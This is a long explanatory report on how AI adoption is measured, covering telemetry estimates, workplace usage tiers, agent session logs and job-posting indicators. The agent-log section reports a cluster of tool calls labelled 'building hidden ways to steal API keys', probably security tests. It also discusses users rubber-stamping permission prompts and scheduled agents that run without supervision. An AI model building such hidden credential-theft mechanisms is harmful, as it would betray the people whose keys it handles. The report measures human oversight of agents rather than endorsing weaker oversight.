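The measure assumes that people Microsoft can't observe use AI about as much as those it can. Suppose 40% of a country's Windows users use AI, 80% of its people are online, and half of those use Windows. If everyone else online is just as likely to use AI, the national rate is 32% (0.8 × 0.4). If they are half as likely, Microsoft's records would be the same, but the national rate would be 24%, with 16 percentage points from Windows users and 8 from the others.

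The estimate could be too high or too low. People who own only a phone may use chatbots less than office workers do, while programmers with Macs may use them more. The mix of these users also varies by country, so a wrong assumption could distort the rankings as well as the rates.

Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not always hold. They checked their results against other AI indexes, where their top five countries all rank in the top 20. This is some evidence that the measure puts the right countries near the top, but not that its rates are accurate. They also found that Google searches for "ChatGPT" were unusually common in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama. They take this as support for their finding of strong demand in developing countries, but it doesn't support the ranking, because none of the five is in the measure's top 30.

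### Nineteen tools and some missing countries

The measure counts only visits to the 19 listed tools, so it leaves out AI features built into other software. It would not count the shopper who got a refund from the help-desk agent, or a clerk who sends replies the agent drafted. If AI reaches people mainly through their office software, banking apps and search engines, the rate could stay flat while AI use grows. A fixed list also becomes outdated. This one omits, for example, Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot made by ByteDance.

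The research site Our World in Data republishes the estimates in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), which describes them as modelled estimates rather than survey data, based mainly on what Microsoft can observe on Windows desktops and tablets. A single visit counts as much as daily use, so the estimates show how many people use AI but not how often. Coverage is weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

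When Microsoft has too little data for a country, it assigns that country the average for its region. Our World in Data warns that several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa therefore have identical values. In Misra and colleagues' table, Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and at least eight other West African countries all have a rate of 8.71%, so these figures can't be used to compare them with each other.

Regional averages can also produce strange estimates of AI use among internet users. In the same table, the share is 55% in Burundi and 46% in Norway. The Burundi figure is an East African average divided by Burundi's very low rate of internet access, so it is weak evidence of how Burundians use AI. The researchers did leave such countries out of their comparison of the 15 least connected ones.

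### Who counts as an active user at work?

An employer knows exactly who has access to a tool, so it doesn't need to estimate a population, but it must decide how much use makes someone count as a user. Microsoft's Copilot dashboard requires only one intentional action in 28 days. A separate Microsoft method has five tiers: non-user, low, novice, habitual and power user. The habitual tier requires nine active weeks out of twelve. Power users also average at least 15 actions a week, according to Young.

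Even the habitual tier can include very light use, such as asking Copilot to summarise one email every Monday. Microsoft attributes the rule to its own usage data and research on habits, but Young notes that the company cites no published source.

The length of the window can greatly change the number of users counted. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, and each has a 5% chance of using Copilot on any working day, regardless of whether they used it on other days. About 50 people use it per day, but about 640 use it at least once over the 20 working days in a 28-day window (1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%). If the same 50 employees used it every day and nobody else did, both counts would be 50.

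The two counts can therefore grow at very different rates. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows* (2026) reported in October 2026 that daily Copilot users had grown more than fivefold. In the first version of the example, raising each employee's daily chance of use from 5% to 25% would also multiply daily users by five, but the 28-day count would rise by only a little over half, from about 640 to 997. A fivefold rise in daily users can thus come largely from existing users opening Copilot more often.

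### Most people keep using AI, but few use it deeply

ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' computer activity, tracked more than 120,000 workers. According to Young, it found that 82% of AI users kept using AI from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% consistently embedded it in their work. In a separate analysis, 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, which is under 24 minutes of a 40-hour week.

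Both percentages are shares of AI users, so the shares of all employees would be lower. The workers also come from firms that bought monitoring software, and those firms may not be typical.

Time spent in a tool is a weak measure of how much it matters. Someone who pastes in a long contract and gets a summary may spend two minutes and save an hour. An agent can work for hours after a minute of instructions. The 57% is good evidence that most of these workers don't spend their days in AI tools, but it doesn't show whether AI has changed their work. The 2% is a more relevant figure for that, though it depends on how ActivTrak defines "embedded".

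### Five stages computed from logs

Young argues that employers should measure how deeply employees use AI, because a count of active users can't distinguish an employee who tries an assistant twice a week from one whose job it has reorganised. Young proposes "adoption telemetry", which uses a tool's logs and a list of everyone with access to assign people to five stages.

| Stage | Proposed requirement |
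|---|---|
| Notice | Has access but no qualifying activity |
| Attempt | Has used the tool at least once |
| Navigate | Active in at least three different weeks |
| Transform | At least six active weeks, with 60% of sessions multi-step and 55% of tasks successful |
| Embed | Meets the Transform requirements and was active in at least 90% of weeks since first use |

The name of the first stage, "Notice", is slightly misleading, because someone in it may never have heard of the tool, or may know about it and have decided against it. Young concedes that logs can't be used to tell these two groups apart and suggests asking people instead.

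The test for multi-step work is also crude. A session qualifies if it has at least 12 turns, because the logs don't record what kind of task the person was doing. If a better model finishes a job in three turns that used to take 15, the session no longer counts as multi-step, so employees could appear to use AI less deeply because the AI had improved.

Young tested the method on six simulated groups of 167 employees each, over 149 days. One group was healthy and each of the others had a different problem. Three of them show why depth matters:

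| Simulated group | Reached regular use (Navigate or beyond) | Reached Transform or Embed | Successful tasks | Overall score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 98.9% | 25.1% | 69.5% | 60.5 |
| Regular but shallow use | 99.4% | 0% | 69.6% | 49.9 |
| Frequent use that mostly fails | 99.4% | 0% | 34.5% | 49.9 |

A dashboard of active users would rate all three groups about equally. The overall score distinguishes the healthy group but is the same for the other two, even though they need different help. Young recommends redesigning the workflow for people whose use is shallow and coaching people whose tasks keep failing. The score should always be reported with the stages and warning signs behind it.

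The method identified the intended problem in every simulated group. But Young designed the groups and the thresholds together, and acknowledges that this makes the test circular and leaves the thresholds unvalidated. The test shows that software can compute the stages from ordinary logs, but not that a real team in the "Transform" stage has changed how it works, or that 60% is a better cut-off than 40%.

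One threshold also depends heavily on ActivTrak's 2% figure. Young treats that figure as an industry-wide norm and sets the limits so that no group can count as healthy at the two deepest steps. Yet a quarter of the simulated healthy group reaches those steps, more than ten times ActivTrak's share. Young's definition may be easier to meet than ActivTrak's, or the simulated employees may be far more enthusiastic than real ones. Determining which explanation is right would require data from real workplaces.

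### Why measure groups and not individuals?

Young intends the method for teams, departments and groups that receive a tool at the same time, because it is meant to find where an organisation's adoption stalls, rather than which employees are falling behind. Scoring individuals would also turn the method into surveillance and damage the trust that honest data depend on. Employees who know that their boss checks for 12-turn sessions can easily produce some. Privacy offices would probably reject individual scores, as would works councils, which represent employees in many European firms.

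Young's software therefore withholds results for groups smaller than a proposed minimum of 50 users. But it has to assign each person a stage before it can total the group, and its code is open source. An employer could change the software to show individual scores, so the protection depends on company rules as well as on the method.

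## What do session logs show about how independently agents work?

Session logs record when an agent starts and stops, which tools it calls, and when the user approves an action or interrupts. These records help show whether people check each step an agent takes or leave it to run for an hour, which a count of active users can't show. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) combines such logs with a sample of API traffic from late 2025 and early 2026.

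### Whole sessions and single tool calls

Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the researchers could follow each session from start to finish, but nearly all of the work done in it is programming. The API sample covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic has no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into one session. The researchers therefore drew 998,481 tool calls at random and analysed each one separately, using the instructions and earlier conversation sent with it. A Claude model did the labelling, as in Anthropic's other studies.

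### Most turns last less than a minute

In Claude Code, a turn begins when Claude starts on an instruction and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months.

The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests the fall came partly from new users, since the user base doubled between January and mid-February, and partly from people returning from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

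The 99.9th percentile of turn length is very sensitive to who is using the product. Suppose enthusiasts account for 100 of every 1,000 turns, and one of those 100 lasts more than 45 minutes. If nobody else's turns are that long, the 99.9th percentile is about 45 minutes. If the number of turns from everyone else then rises from 900 to 1,800, only one turn in 1,900 is that long, and the percentile falls even though the enthusiasts work as before. Turn length also depends on the model's speed, so a faster model can make an agent look less independent.

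Public logs contain a similar tail of long turns. In the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected from volunteers, the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted almost an hour. About 69% of that data comes from Claude Code, so it only partly tests whether other agents behave the same way.

Turn length also misses agents that run side by side. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measures the total time that OpenAI's agent, Codex, spent working for each user in a day. It excludes gaps of more than 30 minutes, when the agent was usually waiting for someone. On 11 June 2026, the median total among OpenAI's own active users was 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile it was about 71 hours, the equivalent of three agents working around the clock.

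About two-thirds of Codex users at organisations other than OpenAI never ran two agents at once during the week studied, compared with 11% at OpenAI, where staff have no usage limits and readily share techniques.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

During the period Anthropic studied, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%.

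Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In Feng and colleagues' terms, users move from approver towards observer as they gain experience.

The logs fit that explanation, but they can't show whether anyone was watching the agent. An interruption may come from someone following every step or from someone who returns after a break to find the agent rewriting the wrong file. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

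Claude also stops itself to ask for clarification. On complex tasks it did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. The most common reason it stopped, at 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches, while only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Baumann and colleagues instead found that agents rarely ask for clarification, possibly because the studies used different definitions or covered a different mix of agents.

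Interruptions account for only a small part of users' corrections. In Baumann and colleagues' data, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but in another 45.7% they let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected the result or reported a failure.

Manual approval may involve less checking than the term implies. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The 97% could mean that almost every action was fine, or that people had stopped reading the prompts. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. Nearly half of active command-line users had also written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, so even a session with manual approval might contain very few prompts.

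On 14 August 2026, Anthropic started making automatic approval the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, with a classifier that blocks actions it flags as risky. Users generally had to choose automatic approval before then, so a higher share of automatic approval in late 2026 would not be evidence of greater trust.

### People choose the goal and Claude chooses the method

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks at who makes the decisions rather than how long the agent runs, because an agent can spend a long time following a detailed plan or make an important choice in ten seconds. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified each as planning (what to do) or execution (how to do it), and attributed it to Claude or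 the user.

On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of execution decisions. A prompt typically led to around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, but occasionally to more than 100. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude controlled the planning.

These shares don't reflect how much each decision matters. Choosing a programming language and choosing to delete a database could each count as one.

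The study also finds that Claude takes about 12 actions per prompt for experts in the subject and five for novices. But the model classified people's expertise from the same transcripts, partly by how precise their instructions were. Precise instructions may let an agent do more before it has to stop, regardless of the writer's expertise.

### What can a model infer from one tool call?

For the API sample, a Claude model scored every tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high one meant that it was operating independently. The researchers set no rigid criteria for each level, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging a single action.

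They then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores:

| Group of tool calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden ways to steal API keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

An average can hide a dangerous call. Nine calls with a risk of 1 and one with a risk of 10 average just 1.9.

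Anthropic believes that many calls like those in the table's first group, which sound alarming, are security tests. A tester can give Claude a fictional company, invented passwords and the same tools a real agent would have, so the request looks much like a real one. The researchers also could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades took place. However, Anthropic's privacy filter may have hidden some rare and genuinely dangerous uses.

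Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, partly because coding agents make many calls per job. Overall, 80% of calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. That 0.8% is about 8,000 calls in the sample, an unknown number of which had no real-world effect.

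The 73% probably overstates human involvement during the call. In manual checks, the model was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes detected involvement where there was none. For example, a message written by a person might be something the agent was moderating, not an instruction. The figure would also miss any human review that happens later, outside the request, and so understate involvement overall.

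A footnote describes the 80% as an upper bound on direct human oversight, but the main text's definition also includes safeguards that need no human, so the 73% is the more relevant figure for oversight. That share was 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones.

### Do people give agents less freedom than they can handle?

Anthropic concludes that agents can work more independently than they do in practice, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". It notes that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without the jumps one might expect at each model release if capability were the only cause. It also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code, whose success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

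The study also mentions a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. As Anthropic acknowledges, the two figures measure different things. METR's is the time a human would need, while a turn's length is the time Claude actually runs. The gap therefore doesn't show that users allow Claude only a seventh of the time it could handle. If Claude finished a five-hour accounting job in ten minutes, the logs would show a ten-minute turn.

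METR's tests also involve no user and no real consequences, and a 50% success rate would be far too low for most companies. A shop wouldn't let an agent issue refunds alone if half of them were wrong. Newer models also widen the apparent gap, regardless of what users do. Baumann and colleagues cite a more recent estimate of 12 hours.

The remaining evidence for an overhang is suggestive at best. Users switch to new models at different times, which could make a sudden jump in capability look gradual. Anthropic's staff may have intervened less because Claude had improved, in which case they were giving it more freedom as its ability grew.

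*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in use or in a pilot, and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 60 who answered a question about how many steps their agent takes before a human intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. The interviewed teams said they set such limits deliberately because reliability was their main problem. One team's agent investigates technical failures and writes a report but can't change the live system.

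The survey reached people mainly through the researchers' networks and events, and it ended in October 2025, so its percentages are poor estimates for all agents today. It is more useful than logs for understanding why teams restrict their agents, because logs record the restriction but not the reason.

When agents work more independently, the work can also be slower and the code less secure. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code that developers kept, Baumann and colleagues found a median of 10.7 minutes of work per 100 lines, compared with 5.5 when people and agents both contributed. The code also had about 3.2 times as many security flaws per line. Those sessions may have involved different work, so the comparison doesn't prove that autonomy caused the problems.

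Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6% between December 2025 and May 2026. Some of that rise could come from people sending more requests, and a request doesn't show that Codex succeeded. Existing logs show how often people step in, but not how often they could safely have let the agent continue. To establish an overhang, researchers would need to give similar tasks to agents under randomly assigned levels of supervision and compare the results.

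### The same task gets more autonomy in a different product

The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index rates autonomy from 1 to 5, according to how much Claude decides on its own. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than sessions in Claude's chat app and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the work on the same kind of task. For instance, the median session that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code.

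Claude Code users also choose the most capable models more often. Among sessions that used Claude Sonnet, a mid-range model, the gap was still 0.26 points. This suggests that product design matters, although people may pick Claude Code because they want to hand over a whole task.

Earlier editions of the index used seven-day samples, while this one samples some conversations every day. Usage varies by date and day of the week, so a researcher with only one week of data could mistake a temporary increase for a trend. Personal conversations rose from about 35% on weekdays to nearly 50% at weekends, and on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

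Anthropic also linked the logs of about 9,700 people to their survey answers. Those who delegated more said that AI could do a larger share of their work on its own. They may have learned this by delegating, or delegated because they already believed it. The sample is far from typical of workers. About 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees.

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares two products from Perplexity, an AI search company, by matching sessions that opened with nearly identical requests in its search tool and in its agent, Computer. The agent worked for 26 minutes per session and the search tool for 33 seconds. Even with similar requests, people who chose the agent may have wanted a more thorough job. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points out that three of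 the four authors work for the company, which also supplied the data.

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, covers Perplexity's browser, Comet, from July to October 2025. It counted a request as agentic only if the agent controlled the browser or acted in another application, such as email. Web searches didn't count. Personal use made up 55% of these requests, and the largest topics were productivity (36%) and learning (21%). In Anthropic's API sample, software engineering dominates. Much of this difference reflects who uses each product, especially since the Comet study excluded business accounts.

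The first group to get Comet made nine times as many agentic requests per person as the group admitted in October. But the first group also had access for about five times as long, so the difference in how intensively they used it was much smaller.

The Comet study measures use, but the product's design is more informative about supervision. Staufer and colleagues note that Comet proceeds by itself once started, while OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations. Two people could therefore make the same request and pay equal attention, but only the one using ChatGPT Agent would get a chance to refuse a sensitive operation.

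### Sessions with no one at the keyboard

The Claude Code figures for turn length, approvals and decisions come only from interactive sessions, in which a person sends instructions. Anthropic describes the excluded non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity. Johnston and colleagues also excluded non-interactive turns, such as those started by a batch script, from Codex's running time.

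An agent that runs every night to update software, or starts whenever a complaint arrives, may work with less supervision than any agent in these figures. If companies move routine jobs from interactive sessions to scheduled ones, human involvement could rise in the remaining interactive sessions while falling across agents as a whole. Anthropic's API sample can include calls from scheduled agents, but the calls can't be linked to each other, so the sample can't show how long those agents ran or when a person last checked on them.

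## What do job postings show about firms that build or use AI?

Job postings are public, unlike session logs, which the company that runs an AI tool usually keeps private. Postings can also show an employer's plans for AI before there is any use to log. They were a good guide to AI adoption in the 2010s, when a firm that wanted AI usually had to hire someone to build it, but they are a much weaker guide now that most firms can buy it.

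### From advertisements to a percentage

Much of the research uses data from Lightcast, a company formerly called Burning Glass. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that Lightcast collects postings from company career pages, job boards and aggregator sites. Employers often advertise one vacancy in several places, so software removes the duplicates and also extracts the job title, location, employer and required skills from the text.

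The researcher then decides which postings count as AI jobs. The simplest rule is to count any posting that lists at least one skill from Lightcast's AI category. *Complement or substitute?* (2024) uses this rule, as does the Stanford AI Index series in Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026). Lightcast updates its list of AI skills every year, so some of the growth in such a series may come from additions to the list.

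To compare industries, researchers also have to link each posting to an employer. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022) assigns each firm to the industry in which it posts the most vacancies. Many postings are lost in linking. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) started with more than 180 million US postings. Of these, 112 million had both an employer's name and at least one skill, and 42 million of those could be matched to publicly listed companies.

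The final indicator is usually the number of AI postings divided by all postings in the same industry or country over the same period.

### Scoring skills instead of listing them

A fixed list of keywords can miss new skills and include some that have little to do with AI. Babina and colleagues instead scored about 15,000 skills by how often they appear with four core terms: artificial intelligence, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision.

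AI-relatedness of a skill = postings that require the skill and have a core term among their required skills or in their job title / all postings that require the skill

For example, TensorFlow, a program for building machine learning models, scores 0.9 because 90% of the postings that require it also contain a core term. A posting's score is the average over all its required skills, and it counts as AI-related if that average is above 0.1. Suppose an employer wants an analyst with four skills:

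| Required skill | AI-relatedness |
|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 0.9 |
| Data modelling | 0.04 |
| Quantitative analysis | 0.03 |
| Microsoft Office | 0.003 |
| Average | 0.243 |

This posting easily passes, but the average also depends on how many skills the employer lists. A posting that requires TensorFlow and eight skills that score as low as Microsoft Office averages 0.103 and counts as AI-related. With a ninth such skill, it averages 0.093 and no longer counts, although the technical work may be identical. Babina and colleagues found similar results with cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.15, so borderline cases probably don't affect their conclusions much.

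Averaging makes the measure better at finding specialists than at finding ordinary jobs that involve AI. Suppose ChatGPT scores 0.5, and a posting for an accountant lists it alongside nine skills that each score 0.003. The average is about 0.05, so the posting doesn't count, but it would count under the simpler rule that requires only one matching skill.

Among listed companies, the share of postings that were AI-related rose from 0.1% in 2010 to 0.8% in 2018. Babina and colleagues compared each firm's share of AI-related postings with its share of AI workers in résumé data. In 2018, the rank correlation was 0.48, or 0.50 after adjusting for factors such as industry, size and location. They describe this correlation as high, but postings can still be a poor guide to an individual firm's share of AI workers.

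### When using AI meant hiring specialists

Acemoglu and colleagues treat AI hiring as one of the "footprints" that adoption leaves. They searched US vacancies from 2010 to 2018 for specialist skills such as neural networks and image recognition. To focus on firms that use AI, they excluded the information and business services sectors, which often sell it.

AI vacancies grew rapidly, especially after 2015. They grew about 16% more at workplaces whose jobs were one standard deviation better suited to AI, roughly the difference between finance and mining. Those workplaces also hired fewer people for other jobs, though the effect was too small to detect across whole occupations or industries. The results were much less clear with one of the three measures of suitability for AI.

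The paper's economic model states the assumption that connects hiring to use:

AI services = the smaller of (AI software and equipment, in-house AI workers)

If a firm buys enough software for ten units of AI services but has enough specialists for only two, it gets only two units. A firm can therefore use more AI only by employing more AI workers, so vacancies are a sensible proxy for adoption. According to a footnote, postings would understate AI use if firms could outsource the specialists' work.

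### Buying AI without hiring anyone

Firms now usually get AI from vendors instead of building it themselves. A help-desk software vendor may hire two engineers to build a refund agent, but the 300 customers that switch it on don't need to hire anyone. Job postings would identify the vendor but miss those customers. Other firms get AI through an update to software they already own.

AI use inside firms also extends well beyond specialists. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia, 2026) linked ChatGPT Enterprise records to workers' roles at more than 1,500 organisations and found active use across job functions and seniority levels, with especially intense use among early-career workers. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, reports that about 43% of US workers in its survey regularly used AI at work in 2025, while only 4.2% of US postings on the site mentioned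 AI that December. A survey of workers and a count of new vacancies measure different things, but the gap is far too large to treat the share of postings as a rate of use.

One response is to look for people who install AI rather than invent it. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) search job postings for "GenAI integrators", who implement or operate generative AI in a firm's own work. They select postings by keyword, then use a language model to check whether each one describes such a role. They classify a firm as an adopter if it has at least one confirmed posting.

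By March 2025, 10,433 firms met this definition. They made up 3.7% of the sample but about 16% of employment. After ChatGPT's launch, AI mentions in workers' own job descriptions rose much more at these firms than elsewhere, which is good evidence that they were using AI more. The increase doesn't show how many of the other 96% were also using AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that their method misses "silent" adoption, such as employees using AI tools without any company project.

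### Builders, users and agents

The share of job postings that mention AI can combine openings for machine learning engineers, marketing managers who write with ChatGPT, and developers who connect agents to company software. A posting for a machine learning engineer suggests that the firm is building AI. A marketing posting that requires AI skills suggests that the firm expects ordinary staff to use AI, which is closer to adoption.

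Indeed's figures suggest that both building and using AI are becoming more common among firms. Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2026) reports that the share of US postings with AI terms reached 5.4% by the end of April 2026. In December 2025, the share was 45% for data and analytics jobs, many of which involve building AI. But over the year it had also risen from 8.4% to 14.9% in marketing and from 4.4% to 8.8% in human resources.

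Mentions of AI agents in job postings are growing quickly, possibly from a very small base. On the Australian job site SEEK, mentions of agentic AI rose 199% in the year to September 2026, compared with 31% for generative AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)*. Mentions of Claude rose 274% in one quarter. These percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying counts, since a rise from 10 advertisements to 37 would also be about 270%.

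In *Forty-Four Percent Of Job Postings Said Workday And The Word Was Ours*, Lane (2026) counts companies instead. Lane found MCP in postings from 102 companies and Claude in postings from 380, compared with 518 for Sarbanes-Oxley, a 2002 US law on financial reporting. The title refers to a false match for the software company Workday that Lane's own process apparently introduced. As with help pages, searches for "agent" produce false matches, such as postings for insurance agents.

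Even a correct match is weak evidence of what agents are allowed to do. A company that wants a developer with MCP experience may be planning a tool that only searches its documents.

### Fashionable wording and a law in Ontario

Employers may also mention AI to seem modern. Indeed Hiring Lab analysed the text around AI terms in several hundred thousand US postings from July 2024 to June 2025.

| Main context of the AI mention | Share of postings that mention AI |
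|---|---|
| Building AI or using it directly | 52% |
| AI tools for recruiting | 14% |
| No clear context | About 25% |

The remaining postings covered smaller categories, such as matching truck drivers with loads. The postings with no clear context had phrases like "we are an AI-first company". Nearly 74% of all postings used the general term "AI", and 2% named ChatGPT. In food preparation, 95% of AI mentions were about recruiting tools, so a restaurant could count as an AI employer because applicants schedule their interviews with a chatbot.

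Disclosure rules can heavily distort the trend in job postings that mention AI. Since the start of 2026, Ontario has required employers with at least 25 staff to disclose in job postings whether they use AI to recruit or screen candidates. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the share of Ontario postings mentioning AI rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026. The share also rose from 4% to 12% in the rest of Canada, partly because large retailers included the same disclosure in other provinces. The average across nine other advanced economies was 7%.

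Indeed concludes that its Ontario figure now mainly measures the use of AI in recruitment. A change in disclosure can look like a surge in adoption, as with the VS Code setting that added Copilot's name to commits. An analyst could avoid this mistake by counting only mentions of AI that describe the job's duties or required skills.

### When total hiring falls

The share of postings that mention AI can also rise because employers are advertising fewer other jobs. On Indeed, a record 4.2% of postings mentioned AI in December 2025, although the number of these postings was still below its early 2022 peak, because total postings had fallen further.

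| Postings | Change in AI postings | Change in all postings | Implied change in AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US jobs, February 2020 to December 2025 | +134% | +6% | +121% |
| US tech jobs, same period | +45% | −34% | +120% |
| Australian jobs, year to October 2026 | +73% | −6% | +84% |

AI's share of job postings grew by almost the same proportion in tech as in the US job market as a whole. The overall growth came from more AI postings, but much of the growth in tech came from a decline in total tech postings. The Australian figures in Dynamic Business' *What SEEK’s new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking* show a milder version of the same effect.

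If employers stopped advertising warehouse jobs but kept advertising for programmers, AI's share of postings would rise even if no employer changed the wording of its postings. Publishing the number of AI postings beside their share makes this visible. Holding the mix of occupations constant also helps.

### Unfilled vacancies, small firms and missing countries

As Babina and colleagues note, a firm that can't fill its AI vacancies will appear to have invested more in AI than it has. But a firm that acquires an AI start-up gains specialists without advertising for them. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) finds that the number of US postings per external hire has risen for six years. An equal rise across all jobs wouldn't affect AI's share of postings, but firms may have to advertise hard-to-fill AI roles more often than others.

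Small AI-using firms are easy to miss because they post few vacancies. Suppose 2% of postings at every AI-using firm mention AI. A firm with 500 vacancies is almost certain to have at least one such posting, while a firm with five has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98⁵). A method that counts a firm as an adopter if it has at least one such posting will therefore find large adopters much more reliably than small ones. This could partly explain why the adopters Hosseini and Lichtinger identify are so much larger than the average firm.

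Some vacancies never appear online. The Burning Glass data covered about 60–70% of all US vacancies, and online postings overrepresent technical and professional jobs. International comparisons cover few countries. Indeed's Canadian analysis compares ten advanced economies, and *Complement or substitute?* covers only the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand. Such data can't show how AI is spreading in most of the developing world. Device telemetry has problems too, but it provides some estimates there.

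### Do postings come before or after AI use?

Whether a firm posts a job before or after it adopts AI probably depends on the job. A company advertising for its first machine learning engineer may be a year from having a working system, while one that wants an accountant who can use Copilot has probably already bought it.

Hosseini and Lichtinger caution that a firm may start using generative AI before its first integrator posting or several quarters after it. At the firms they studied, junior employment began to fall relative to other firms about two quarters after that posting, and was down 8% after eight quarters. This timing is consistent with firms deploying AI around when they advertise. But Hosseini and Lichtinger also think firms may have cut junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, so the timing of the decline can't establish when AI use began.

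Other records support some of the comparisons that job postings allow between industries and firms. Schubert (2026) found in *Organizational Technology Ladders* that the industries that mention generative AI most in job postings also tend to report using it most in earnings calls, where executives discuss results with investors. But employers choose the wording in both, so a fashion for AI could raise both measures. Spending is harder to exaggerate, and Revelio Labs reports broadly similar employment results whether researchers identify AI adopters from spending data or from integrator postings. The two methods may still identify different firms.

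Neither comparison shows whether firms post AI jobs before or after they start using AI. To find out, researchers would need to compare the date of each firm's first AI posting with the date of its first payment for an AI product or its first API call, and include firms that started using AI without ever advertising an AI job.

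## Why do the measures disagree, and how far can their biases be corrected?

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares survey estimates of AI use at the end of 2025. About 18% of US firms used AI, according to a Census Bureau survey of businesses, and about 41% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs, according to a survey of individuals. About 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey that asked executives about their firms and gave more weight to firms with more employees.

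All three figures could describe the same economy. Suppose it has 100 firms:

| | Firms | Workers | Firms that use AI | Workers at those firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms (10 workers each) | 90 | 900 | 8 | 80 |
| Large firms (280 workers each) | 10 | 2,800 | 10 | 2,800 |
| All | 100 | 3,700 | 18 | 2,880 |

Counting every firm equally gives an adoption rate of 18%. Weighting by employment gives 78%, because the 18 firms that use AI employ 2,880 of the 3,700 workers. If 1,520 workers use AI themselves, a survey of workers gives 41%.

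The US economy is similarly lopsided. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, while firms with fewer than 50 make up 95% and employ 27%.

### Weighting closes only part of the gap

In the invented economy, weighting accounts for the whole gap because every large firm uses AI. Allen thinks differences in sampling and units are probably the main reason for the real gap too, but the Census data suggest they matter much less. According to Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026), weighting the Census answers by employment raises the rate from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap between 18% and 78%.

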